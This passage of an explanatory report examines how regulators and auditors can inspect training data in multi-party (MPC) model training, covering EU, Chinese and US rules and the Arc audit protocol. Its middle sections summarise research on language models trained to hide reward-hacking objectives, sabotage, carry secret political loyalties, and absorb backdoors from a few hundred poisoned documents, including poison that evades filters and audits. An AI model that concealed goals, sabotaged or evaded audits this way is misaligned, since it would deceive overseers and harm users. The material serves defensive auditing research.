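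The Omnibus addresses deletion for some systems by letting the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor, order companies under its authority to keep any data it needs to assess compliance. The Office's inspectors may now also enter those companies' premises in the EU and copy records. These powers cover systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. But the financial supervisor still oversees systems that banks provide for their financial services, and the Omnibus gave it no matching power to order retention.

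### Could a joint computation count as full access?

Suppose the banks offer the supervisor a joint computation instead of their files, such as a count of borrowers under 25 or of refusals in each region.

The wording partly supports each side. Access must be "full", and it must be to the datasets themselves, not to facts about them. But supervisors get access only as far as their tasks require, Article 78 forbids requests for data that isn't strictly necessary, and the Act expressly allows remote tools. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou note that neither the articles nor the recitals explain when access is relevant or necessary, or when remote access is appropriate. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

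A lawyer for the banks could argue that if a count shows whether the data represents young borrowers, reading their files is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. The supervisor's lawyer could reply that the supervisor can't know what it needs until it has looked at the data. Article 10 also covers labelling, cleaning and errors, which an inspector may recognise only by seeing the records. If the provider could decide which questions the supervisor may ask, the supervisor would hardly have "full" access.

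The supervisor seems to have the better argument. It may accept a joint computation when the result answers its question, and Article 78 gives it a reason to prefer one, but nothing in the Act entitles the banks to insist on it. A remote query system is easier to defend if the supervisor can run any query, including one that displays individual records, because it is then a tool for remote access in the ordinary sense, whether it runs on a bank's own server or in protected hardware. A system that returns only totals is closer to the joint computation.

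The banks would be unwise to rely on joint computations alone. Each bank can still open its own file, so the three can promise regulators full access as a fallback, as long as they keep the files and commit to them before training.

### Weaker powers over general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which the European Commission enforces through the AI Office. Providers must write technical documentation, and Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The summary does not give anyone access to the data itself.

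Under Article 91, the Commission can also request the provider's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate the model. Article 92 gives it access for this through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, but neither article mentions training data.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, sets detailed rules for evaluations. It lists internal access, model weights, hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use, but again not training data. The list is open-ended, however, and access may extend to everything the provider's employees can see, and beyond. Some employees of an ordinary company can see its training data, but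 no employee of bank 1 can see the other banks' records, so employee-level access wouldn't reveal them.

A lawyer for the Commission could argue that training data is "additional information" under Article 91, or a part of the model needed for an evaluation. Article 74 supports the opposite reading, since lawmakers named training data there but not here.

The Commission may appoint outside experts, who must keep business secrets confidential. It may also order the provider to turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. An auditor can therefore have secrets too, so an audit by joint computation would ideally hide the auditor's question from the banks as well as the banks' records from the auditor.

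The banks are unlikely to fall under this regime. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider of one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. The small adapters that MPC can train today require far less.

### China's sampling rules

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, is much more specific about how to check training data. It covers generative AI services for the public, so a credit-scoring model falls outside it. But it would apply if three Chinese banks trained a customer-service chatbot on their past conversations with customers and bank 1 provided it to the public.

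Under China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, a provider must explain the sources, scale, types and labelling rules of its training data to government inspectors and give them the technical and data support they need. The inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. Standards with the prefix GB/T are formally voluntary, but this one supports the filing and registration required of services able to influence public opinion.

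Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Before collecting data from a source, the provider must check a random sample, and it may not collect from that source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection it must sample again, and it may not train on data from a source that exceeds that limit. It must then filter all the remaining data with keywords, classification models, manual spot checks or other methods.

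The term "illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, pornography, many kinds of discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. The standard therefore serves political censorship as well as safety.

An appendix suggests how assessors can test compliance:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Content, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | at least 96% acceptable |
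| Content, with software | 10% of the data of each type | at least 98% acceptable |
| The provider's records of its checks on sources | 10% of the records | no source above 5% used |
| Data the provider collected itself | 1,000 items | a collection record for every item |
| Further items from that sample | 100 items | none that others had expressly barred from collection |
| Purchased data | 10% of transaction records | contracts, suppliers' commitments and evidence of review |

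Text from a chatbot's training data could therefore contain up to 160 unacceptable items in a manual sample of 4,000 and still pass.

The standard counts each data provider as a source, so bank 1 would have to check bank 2 and bank 3 separately. A joint computation could apply keywords or a classification model to their hidden conversations and report the share that failed. For the manual check, however, a person must read thousands of conversations, some of them bank 2's. That person could be an outside assessor instead of a bank 1 employee.

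Bank 1 faces a more direct obstacle if its arrangement with the other banks counts as commercial. It must then obtain commitments about the source, quality and safety of their data, with supporting materials, and may not use the data without them. It must also review the commitments, the materials and the training data itself. If "review" means that bank 1 must look at the data, ordinary MPC training doesn't meet the standard, though a check on shares might satisfy a looser reading. The standard also requires consent from the people whose personal information is in the data, and separate consent for sensitive information. Bank 1 can't verify either kind of consent from shares alone.

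CSET doubts that Chinese authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because competition in the country's AI industry is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

### Public summaries and court inspections in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 74. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the data was collected. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it forces developers to disclose trade secrets.

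AB 2013 creates no right to inspect data, so confidentiality depends only on how much the developer has to publish. The law doesn't cover a credit-scoring model, but if the banks trained a chatbot, bank 1 would have to name the other banks as sources and state whether their data contains personal information. To find out, bank 1 could ask the other banks or run a joint computation that counts items such as account numbers. Because the law requires only an approximate size for the data, no bank could subtract its own share to find exactly how much the others contributed.

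Copyright lawsuits go further, because in an American civil case each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. The inspector is then a private plaintiff instead of a regulator. To protect trade secrets, judges issue protective orders that limit who may see the material and how they may use it. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect training data in a secured room, on a computer without internet access. In a separate case, *The New York Times* and other publishers searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that the company provided. They had spent more than 150 hours on this when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their search results in November 2024. Plaintiffs may have full access in principle, but they depend on equipment that the other side controls.

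Under the federal rules, a party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control". If a publisher sued bank 1 over its chatbot, bank 1 would have to produce its own data and the model. It doesn't possess the other banks' files, and whether it controls them depends largely on the contract. Some courts ask whether a party has a legal right to obtain the material, and others ask whether it could obtain it in practice. So if bank 2 promised to open its files on request, which would help with a European supervisor, an American plaintiff could also obtain those files through bank 1. Even without that promise, the publisher could subpoena banks 2 and 3, and a judge could put them under the same protective order.

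### Four kinds of demand

These rules ask for different things from the three banks, and a scheme that satisfies one demand may be useless for another.

| Demand | Legal basis | What the banks must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reading raw data | Article 74; inspection in US lawsuits | records that a person can open and search |
| Sampling | China's standard | randomly chosen records from each bank |
| Verifying a stated property | Article 10; the public summaries in the EU and California; China's 5% limit | an answer about the hidden data, with evidence that it is correct |
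| Tracing a failure to its source | incident investigations under the AI Act; China's rules on backdoors | a link from the model's bad behaviour to a record or a bank |

Letting a supervisor read the raw data conflicts most with the reason for using MPC, although the supervisor can read each bank's file without any bank seeing another's. Sampling exposes fewer people's data, but someone still reads real records, and the banks must not be able to choose which records are sampled.

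Many of the duties require the training data to have some property, such as being representative or coming from acceptable sources. MPC is best suited to verifying such properties, and a supervisor could in principle check much of this without reading any records. But the supervisor's power to inspect is broader than these duties. Proof that the banks' data is representative could satisfy Article 10, and the supervisor could still demand the files under Article 74.

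Tracing starts from the model's behaviour instead of the data. Suppose the model begins to refuse nearly all applicants from one district. If this amounts to unlawful discrimination, it may be a serious incident under Article 73 of the Act, which bank 1 must report and investigate. The Chinese standard requires providers to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and deal with any they find. Bank 1 may be able to reproduce the refusals, but it can't tell whether they come from its own records, a labelling error at bank 2 or records that someone at bank 3 altered on purpose. To find out, an investigator needs to know which records influenced the refusals and which bank entered them.

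## What looking at training data can and cannot reveal about safety

An auditor can learn a lot about a model without seeing any training data. For example, a supervisor can submit test applications to the three banks' credit model and check whether it rejects one group of applicants more often than another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated this kind of audit on 1,650 small classifiers, with between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internals did.

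Letting auditors see the training data is therefore worth the loss of privacy mainly where such tests fail. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that isolated tests of models can't settle every safety claim, and that auditors of the most capable systems need deep, secure access to non-public information, including how companies train those systems. The best evidence for this view comes from models that behave well in almost every situation a tester would think of.

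### Models that hide what they learned

Marks and colleagues report the best-known experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and not to admit doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to samples of the training data, and notes that the team without access to the data failed.

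According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that failed could only query the model, while successful investigators had both its weights and its training data. The experiment therefore can't show whether access to the weights or to the data mattered more.

Auditors with good tools can also fail. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and examine the model's internal workings. It solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%.

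Testing works much better when a model does not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly, and did not flag two harmless models.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested both the models and the data for the same attack. The researchers trained models to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views in favour of one politician, and to behave normally with everyone else. The models gave this encouragement in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it. The researchers then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty, such as asking outright or writing the start of the model's answer for it. None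 worked unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best technique succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

For the data, they mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had a small AI model rate 100 random conversations for how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three. These numbers are tiny. At the lowest level, 100 conversations should include about three poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave two of them lower ratings, though finding one is enough for an auditor to start an investigation.

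This attack left a lot of evidence in the data because the models needed tens of thousands of conversations to learn such complicated behaviour. In the same setup, a model learned to respond to a fixed trigger phrase after fewer than 900 examples.

### How few bad documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. To test this assumption, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained every model size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more data, and also trained the two smallest sizes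 on half and double that amount.

The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until it saw the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest training set, the 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000.

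Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that normally follows.

Anyone who opened one of the poisoned pretraining documents would notice the gibberish, but a small random sample would almost certainly miss all 250. Software can scan every document. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, ran two such filters on a standard backdoor dataset. One looked for unusually frequent words and the other was an AI judge, and both caught every poisoned sample. A tester who has only the model and doesn't know the trigger would see nothing unusual. Access to the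 data therefore helps auditors detect this kind of attack, if they can search all of it.

### Dangerous knowledge that developers leave out

Auditors may also want to confirm that something is absent from the training data. Some developers remove text on dangerous subjects before training so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models. The researchers flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. In the milder one, a text classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless.

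The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of biothreat-related knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. An auditor could have learned this by testing the models. The data matters because a less durable safeguard can produce similar test results. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which scrambles the way a finished model processes dangerous topics, and the two did about equally well on ordinary tests. But further training on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid the circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on biothreat-related text.

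An auditor with only test scores could not tell whether a model never learned the material or learned it and suppresses it. The auditor could find out by checking the training data, or by getting the weights and trying to retrain the model.

Researchers disagree about how much this durability matters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a retraining attack as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting properties of viral proteins, but training on the removed sequences restored the ability for about $80 or less.

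Both calculations assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining it to be the main obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. The cost of an attack therefore depends heavily on how easily the attacker can find the missing material elsewhere. An attacker who is one of the data owners may already have it.

Filtering has other limits that a clean training set would not reveal. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up without specific facts.

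### Data that looks harmless

Reviewers can miss harmful training data because it doesn't always look harmful. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then trained a "student" model on the remaining answers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student often shared the teacher's preference, even though a reviewer who read its entire training set would have seen only numbers.

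Later work suggests this effect is fragile. It nearly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it also disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of training a LoRA adapter. With an adapter, it depended on the adapter's width and on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones from training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out, compared with 9% for the original model.

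For joint training this is limited comfort, because VeilTune trains exactly this kind of adapter.

Draganov and colleagues also developed a stronger attack that works across model families. The poisoned data consists of ordinary questions with short, harmless-looking answers. In the main tests, no filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned samples, which is about the rate of false alarms on clean data. One filter was an AI judge that had been told how the attack worked and what it promoted. Having another model reword every answer didn't reliably help either. When trained on the reworded data, GPT-4.1 still gave the promoted answer to 44% of questions about its favourite religion, compared with 64% when the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data.

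The researchers didn't formally test the samples on human reviewers, though the samples looked harmless to the researchers themselves. In most experiments they poisoned the whole dataset, and the attack weakened as the poisoned share fell. A data owner contributing a small part of the training data would therefore have less influence with this attack than with the 250-document one.

Here testing the model was more useful than reading the data. When the researchers asked the models directly about their preferences, an AI judge flagged something odd in every test of the poisoned models and in 30% of the tests of a clean one. The same questions were much less effective on models that showed the preference only after a trigger, so an attacker who poisons the data this way and adds a trigger might evade both data review and model testing.

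Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where data came from as well as what it contains. If bank 2 bought synthetic conversations from a supplier, for example, an auditor should ask which model wrote them and who instructed it, because the conversations alone may give no clue.

### Tracing bad behaviour back to the data

An auditor may also start with a model that has already misbehaved and look for the cause. *Training-data attribution* estimates how much each record contributed to a behaviour, often by comparing how different records change the model's weights.

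Such estimates are hard to check because the true cause is usually unknown. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), the researchers created a known cause by rewarding a small language model for answering one nonsense word with another. When they retrained the model without the training samples responsible, its score for the behaviour fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs. Removing the same number of random samples made no difference. These results are preliminary because the runs predate the researchers' own integrity checks.

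The experiment also shows why tracing takes so much work. The most convincing way to test a suspicion is to retrain the model without the suspected records. Even VeilTune's small demonstration run takes nearly 28 hours over a wide-area network, and an investigator would need another run for each suspicion. The computing parties would also have to keep the data, or its owners would have to enter it again.

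Even when an auditor finds the records responsible for a behaviour, they may not look serious enough to explain it. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. A reviewer could recognise the insecure code but would be unlikely to guess from it how the model would later answer questions about other subjects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies training-data attribution to emergent misalignment.

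### Why joint training makes poisoning harder to catch

In ordinary training, a developer can filter the whole dataset, read anything suspicious and search the data again after an incident. In an MPC run, each participant can inspect only its own data. If the three banks train a chatbot on their customer conversations, bank 3 could add a few hundred poisoned conversations without breaking the protocol, and the other two banks could not inspect them.

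*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* describes this as an unsolved problem. It warns that a malicious participant can covertly influence the model, and proposes a way to trace the damage to the responsible party afterwards. The threat of being traced may deter a bank with a reputation to lose, but tracing can't undo harm the model has already caused.

The honest banks also can't count on their own data to dilute the poison. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a hundred times more clean data made little difference. Banks 1 and 2 could supply nearly all the conversations, and the model could still contain bank 3's backdoor.

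The data owners may not know about the attack. Suppose someone posts 270 poisoned pages on the web and three companies each collect a different 90 for a joint language model. Each company has fewer than the 100 documents that failed in the pretraining experiments, but together they have more than the 250 that worked. A similar problem affects privacy. A passage that appears once in each company's file appears three times in the joint training data, and models are more likely to memorise repeated text. No company can detect the repetition from its own file.

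### Defences that keep the records hidden

Some defences run inside the joint computation, so nobody has to read the records. The simplest are input checks. The protocol can reject a loan with a negative term, or a repayment label other than 0 or 1. It can also require a valid signature on each record. These checks can't catch a false record if its values are plausible and its signature is valid. They catch even less in free text, where almost any sequence of words is a valid input.

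The banks could also measure whether each bank's data improves the model on an agreed test set, and exclude any bank whose data makes it worse. This catches careless labelling and crude sabotage, but not a well-made backdoor, which leaves the model's performance on ordinary inputs intact.

Another approach limits how far one owner can move the model. Suppose the three banks' data would change a weight by 0.9, 1.1 and 40. The average is 14, so bank 3 largely determines the result. If the protocol uses the median, the change is 1.1. Finding the median requires comparing hidden values, which is slow in MPC, and the approach assumes that most owners are honest. It also fails if bank 3 keeps its changes within the normal range.

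The median can also harm honest owners. If bank 3 really has many young borrowers, its data may produce a change of 3 while the other two banks' data produce changes of about 1. The protocol would treat that difference like an attack, because an unusual group of customers and a malicious bank can produce the same numbers. The finished model might then serve young borrowers badly.

The banks could instead train three separate models and decide each application by majority vote. Bank 3's model can't change the outcome when the other two agree, but it determines the outcome whenever they disagree. However, each model learns from only one bank's data. For the three hospitals, each with too few patients, this would defeat the purpose of working together.

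Differential privacy could help too. In its basic form, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. But an attacker can add many records, and for *k* of them the limit grows to

$$e^{k\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.1, a single record can change a probability by at most about 10%. For 250 records, the limit is a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. The actual effect may be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack.

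Finally, the banks could end the training with data they all trust, such as a public dataset. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and they did not find a reliable rule. The banks couldn't tell when to stop, because they can't test for a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

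### Where each hazard shows

The right kind of access depends on what the auditor is looking for.

| Hazard | Where it shows | What makes it hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from crude poisoned text | Single records | The auditor may have to search the whole dataset |
| Hidden loyalty taught through many conversations | Single records, if the harmful ones are explicit | A monitor may miss some of them |
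| Dangerous knowledge | Single records; keyword counts for each owner | The model can still use information from a prompt |
| Too few records from some group | Aggregate statistics, often only for all owners combined | One owner's gap may be filled by another's data |
| Poisoned or repeated text spread thinly over several files | Number of copies: only in combination across owners | Each file may contain too few copies to raise concern |
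| Preference passed on through harmless-looking data | Only in the model | A trigger can hide it from tests; the data's origin may be the only other clue |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow bad training | Narrow fault in single records; broad effect only in the model | The records don't reveal how far the effect will spread |
| Unequal treatment of applicants | The model's decisions | Finding the cause may still require the data |

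## Running the audit as a second joint computation

Some problems in the banks' training data show up only when someone searches all three files together. The banks could allow this by entering their files into a second MPC run, perhaps a year after training, that computes only the auditor's answer. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest design for this, a system called Arc. One of its motivating examples is a group of banks that jointly train a creditworthiness model.

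### Why a trusted auditor isn't enough

Even if the banks trusted the auditor enough to send their files, the auditor couldn't tell whether they were the ones used in training. If bank 3 added a few hundred poisoned records before training, it would send a copy without them. An honest bank could also send the wrong file by accident, for example after cleaning up its database. To rule this out, the auditor would have to watch the whole training run and every later prediction.

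In theory the banks could train the model, serve customers and handle audits in one very long MPC run. Lycklama and colleagues consider that infeasible. MPC slows down badly as parties join, and every customer and auditor would be a party. The computing parties would also have to store their shares for years and refresh them periodically. Arc instead uses separate, shorter runs for training, prediction and audit, and connects them with signed receipts.

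### From training to audit

Arc works as follows for the three banks. Bank 1 owns the model, and a customer applies for a loan.

1. Each bank commits to its file and enters the file as shares. The computing parties check that the shares match the commitment.
2. The computing parties jointly draw the random numbers that training needs. If one party could choose them, it could pick a harmful order for the records without changing any record.
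3. They train the model, commit to it and to the random numbers, and sign the full list of commitments. Each party holds only a share of the signing key, so none of them can sign alone.
4. Each bank checks that its own commitment is on the list, then signs the list too. Bank 1 receives the model along with the commitments and signatures, which form the training receipt.
5. The customer enters the loan application into a new MPC run, and bank 1 enters the model. The computing parties check the model against the receipt, compute the decision, commit to the application and the decision, and sign again. Bank 1 adds its signature, and the customer gets the decision and a longer receipt.
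6. If the customer later wants an audit, she presents this receipt and names one of the permitted audit functions. She enters the application and the decision again, bank 1 enters the model, and all three banks enter their training files. The computing parties check every signature, and every input against its commitment.
7. If everything matches, they compute the audit function and open the result only to the customer.

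The banks can also train the model or make predictions without MPC, but whoever does so must then supply a zero-knowledge proof that the computation was correct.

### Checking that a file is the same

Arc's check of a file uses only additions and multiplications by public numbers, which are fast on shares. The more obvious method, recomputing the file's commitment inside the MPC run, is slow with an ordinary hash function because hashing uses many operations that are slow on shares.

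Suppose bank 2's whole file is the three numbers 3, 5 and 2, and the parties again work modulo 101. Before training, the bank treats these numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, *g*(*z*) = 3*z* + 5*z*² + 2*z*³, and commits to it. The commitment is short, and it allows the bank to prove later what the polynomial equals at any given point without showing the coefficients. At audit time the bank enters its file as shares, and the parties then draw a random point, say 4. They compute

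$$g(4) = 3\cdot 4 + 5\cdot 16 + 2\cdot 64 = 220 \equiv 18 \pmod{101}.$$

If the bank enters the altered file (3, 5, 1) instead, the sum is 156, or 55 modulo 101. The bank would then have to prove that its committed polynomial equals 55 at the point 4, and it can't, because the true value is 18.

Opening the 18 would leak information about the file, because anyone could test guesses against it. The bank therefore picks a random mask, say 50, commits to it and also enters it as shares. The parties open only the sum, 18 + 50 = 68, and the bank proves that the committed polynomial's value at that point plus the committed mask equals 68. Every mask from 0 to 100 was equally likely, so the 68 reveals nothing about the file.

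The order of these steps matters. If the bank knew in advance that the point would be 4, it could enter the altered file together with a mask of 13, although it had committed to 50. The sum would be 55 + 13 = 68 and the check would pass. Because the bank must fix its file and its mask before the parties draw the point, it can only hope for a lucky one. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so for a file of *d* numbers and a modulus *p*,

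$$\Pr[\text{an altered file passes}] \le \frac{d}{p}.$$

In the small example, this chance is at most 3 in 101. Arc's modulus has about 250 binary digits, so even with a file of a billion numbers the chance is below 1 in 10⁶⁰.

The commitment scheme that Lycklama and colleagues chose for the check depends on a secret number from its setup, which someone must then destroy. A bank that knew this number could make its old commitment match a different file. Lycklama and colleagues suggest generating the number inside MPC or leaving the setup to the auditor. The auditor couldn't use the number to read anyone's file, but a corrupt auditor could pass it to a bank.

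### Naming the party that stops an audit

Protocols designed to withstand malicious parties usually detect cheating, but the honest parties can't always tell who cheated. For example, a bank could alter a share so that the final check fails, and the failure would look the same whichever party caused it. A bank that expects an embarrassing result could sabotage every audit this way without being identified.

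Arc therefore requires *identifiable abort* for audits, meaning that if a party stops the run by cheating, the others learn which party it was. The receipts provide much of the evidence. If the signatures on a receipt are invalid, the customer is at fault, because an honest customer would have refused that receipt. If the model doesn't match its commitment, bank 1 is at fault, and if a training file doesn't match, the bank that entered it is at fault. A bank can't object later that the list contains the wrong commitment, because it checked and signed the list.

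Identifiable abort makes MPC slower, so the computing parties in Arc first try a faster protocol that stops if something goes wrong. If it stops, they repeat the audit with the slower protocol. The commitments force everyone to use the same inputs again, so a saboteur can delay the audit but can't switch to different data.

However, only the computing parties learn who cheated. Lycklama and colleagues left out a version that outsiders could verify because its overhead would be too high. A regulator that only receives the result must therefore trust what the computing parties report. The regulator could run one of the machines, but the banks would then have to worry about it colluding with another party.

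### What the audit functions reveal

Lycklama and colleagues describe five audit functions, all of which start from a single prediction.

| Question | Uses the training data | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decision stable under small random changes to the application? | no | yes or no |
| Would similar applicants get the same decision? | no | yes or no |
| Which details of the application mattered most? | yes | one number for each detail |
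| Which training records influenced the decision most? | yes | a rank and a score for every record |
| Which owner's data was responsible? | yes | the names of suspected owners |

For the first two, the computing parties make many versions of the application by adding random noise, run the model on each and apply a statistical test. In the fairness version, a regulator or other expert first defines which applicants count as similar. A "no" means only that the test couldn't confirm equal treatment with enough confidence. These functions examine the model, so they are of little use to someone who needs to know what was in the training files.

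The third function replaces some details of the application with values from the training records and measures how the decision changes. It averages over the whole training set, so with 2,500 records and 100 combinations of details, the parties must compute 250,000 predictions on shares.

The fourth function ranks the training records by how closely the model's internal representation of each one resembles that of the application. It then scores them as if the *K* nearest records had voted on the decision. This is a stand-in for the real model, which doesn't take votes. Let *Zᵢ* be 1 if the outcome of the *i*-th nearest record matches the decision and 0 if it doesn't. For *n* records, the farthest one gets the score *sₙ* = *Zₙ*/*n*, and the others follow from

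$$s_i = s_{i+1} + (Z_i - Z_{i+1})\,\frac{\min(K,i)}{K\,i}.$$

These scores can reveal whether each past borrower defaulted. Suppose the model predicts that the customer will default, *K* is 2, and there are four past borrowers. From nearest to farthest, they defaulted, defaulted, repaid and defaulted, and their scores are 0.42, 0.42, −0.08 and 0.25. The customer can work out these outcomes by starting with the last score. It isn't zero, so the farthest borrower defaulted. Moving up the list, a different score means the opposite outcome, and an equal score means the same outcome. With real files, the customer would learn whether each borrower at all three banks had defaulted. The list would give record numbers instead of names, but few banks would knowingly agree to hand it over. Lycklama and colleagues warn that the parties should choose audit functions with care.

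The fifth function, from *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, reveals much less. For each bank, the computing parties briefly train a copy of the model to be unsure about that bank's records. If this weakens the suspicious prediction much more for one bank than for the others, they flag that bank.

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) found a serious weakness in this method. If an attacker puts the same poison into two owners' files, removing either file leaves the other still poisoning the model. Their replacement, *UTrace*, compares gradients to measure how strongly training on each owner's most relevant records would push the model towards the bad prediction, so two owners with poisoned files can both get high scores. They tested it against ten attacks on image, text and malware classifiers, and it still worked when the attacker had spread the poison over several owners'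 files.

None of these functions counts or samples records, though counting and sampling are closer to what the AI Act's data standards and the Chinese rules call for. But Arc can run any function of the files, the model and the prediction. Counting borrowers under 25 should take far less computation than the functions above, since it needs only one comparison per record and no predictions.

### What the receipts and audits cost

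Lycklama and colleagues measured Arc on four models with three computing parties. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the MPC training time and the second is the time Arc adds.

| Model | Semi-honest, local network | Malicious, local network | Semi-honest, wide-area network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income classifier, 3,000 parameters | 2 min + 5 s | 15 min + 14 s | 5.9 h + 24 s |
| Digit recogniser, 431,000 | 2 h + 1.3 min | 14.6 h + 3.9 min | 4.3 days + 2.8 min |
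| Photo classifier, 3.9 million | 15.2 h + 4.2 min | 5.3 days + 13 min | 4.6 weeks + 8.7 min |
| BERT, 85 million, fine-tuned on 2,500 examples | 5.4 days + 11 min | 4.2 weeks + 29 min | 17.3 weeks + 22 min |

These are results from 2024. The researchers extrapolated the BERT times and the last two columns from a limited number of training steps.

The receipts add little time and take up little storage in every setting. In the fastest BERT run, they added 11 minutes. Hashing the data inside MPC would have added 1.1 days, and committing to every number separately would have added 16 weeks. Arc's training receipt takes up 496 bytes and the customer's receipt 720 bytes, however large the model and the files are. With separate commitments, a customer would have to store 11 GB for one BERT prediction.

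Training takes most of the time, and the first column understates how long because it assumes semi-honest parties. Audits matter most when a party might cheat, so the banks would want protection against malicious parties. With that protection, training BERT takes about a month even on a local network. Lycklama and colleagues didn't attempt it over a wide-area network, where they estimated that even the much smaller photo classifier would take 49 weeks. VeilTune has since made fine-tuning much faster, but it also assumes semi-honest parties.

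For predictions, Arc's checks take at least ten times as long as the prediction itself. They take a few seconds for small models and a few minutes for BERT, a delay that might be acceptable for a loan decision but not for a chatbot.

How long an audit takes depends mostly on the function. Tracing a bad prediction to an owner by the older method requires at least one extra round of training per owner. For three banks training BERT, that would take at least 16 days in the fastest setting, although the banks could reuse the adjusted models in later audits. Lycklama and colleagues timed the other four functions but not this one.

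### Auditing one owner at a time, or before training

Arc builds on two earlier systems that are less ambitious and in some ways more practical.

*Cerebro* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed auditing the inputs after an MPC training run. The banks exchange signed commitments before training. In the audit, a third-party auditor first checks that each bank gave everyone the same commitment. The auditor then runs a separate two-party computation with each bank, which checks the file and applies the audit function without showing the auditor any records. If one of these computations stops, the bank must have stopped it, because the design assumes that the auditor never does. Trusting the auditor in this way gives Cerebro a form of identifiable abort without a slower protocol.

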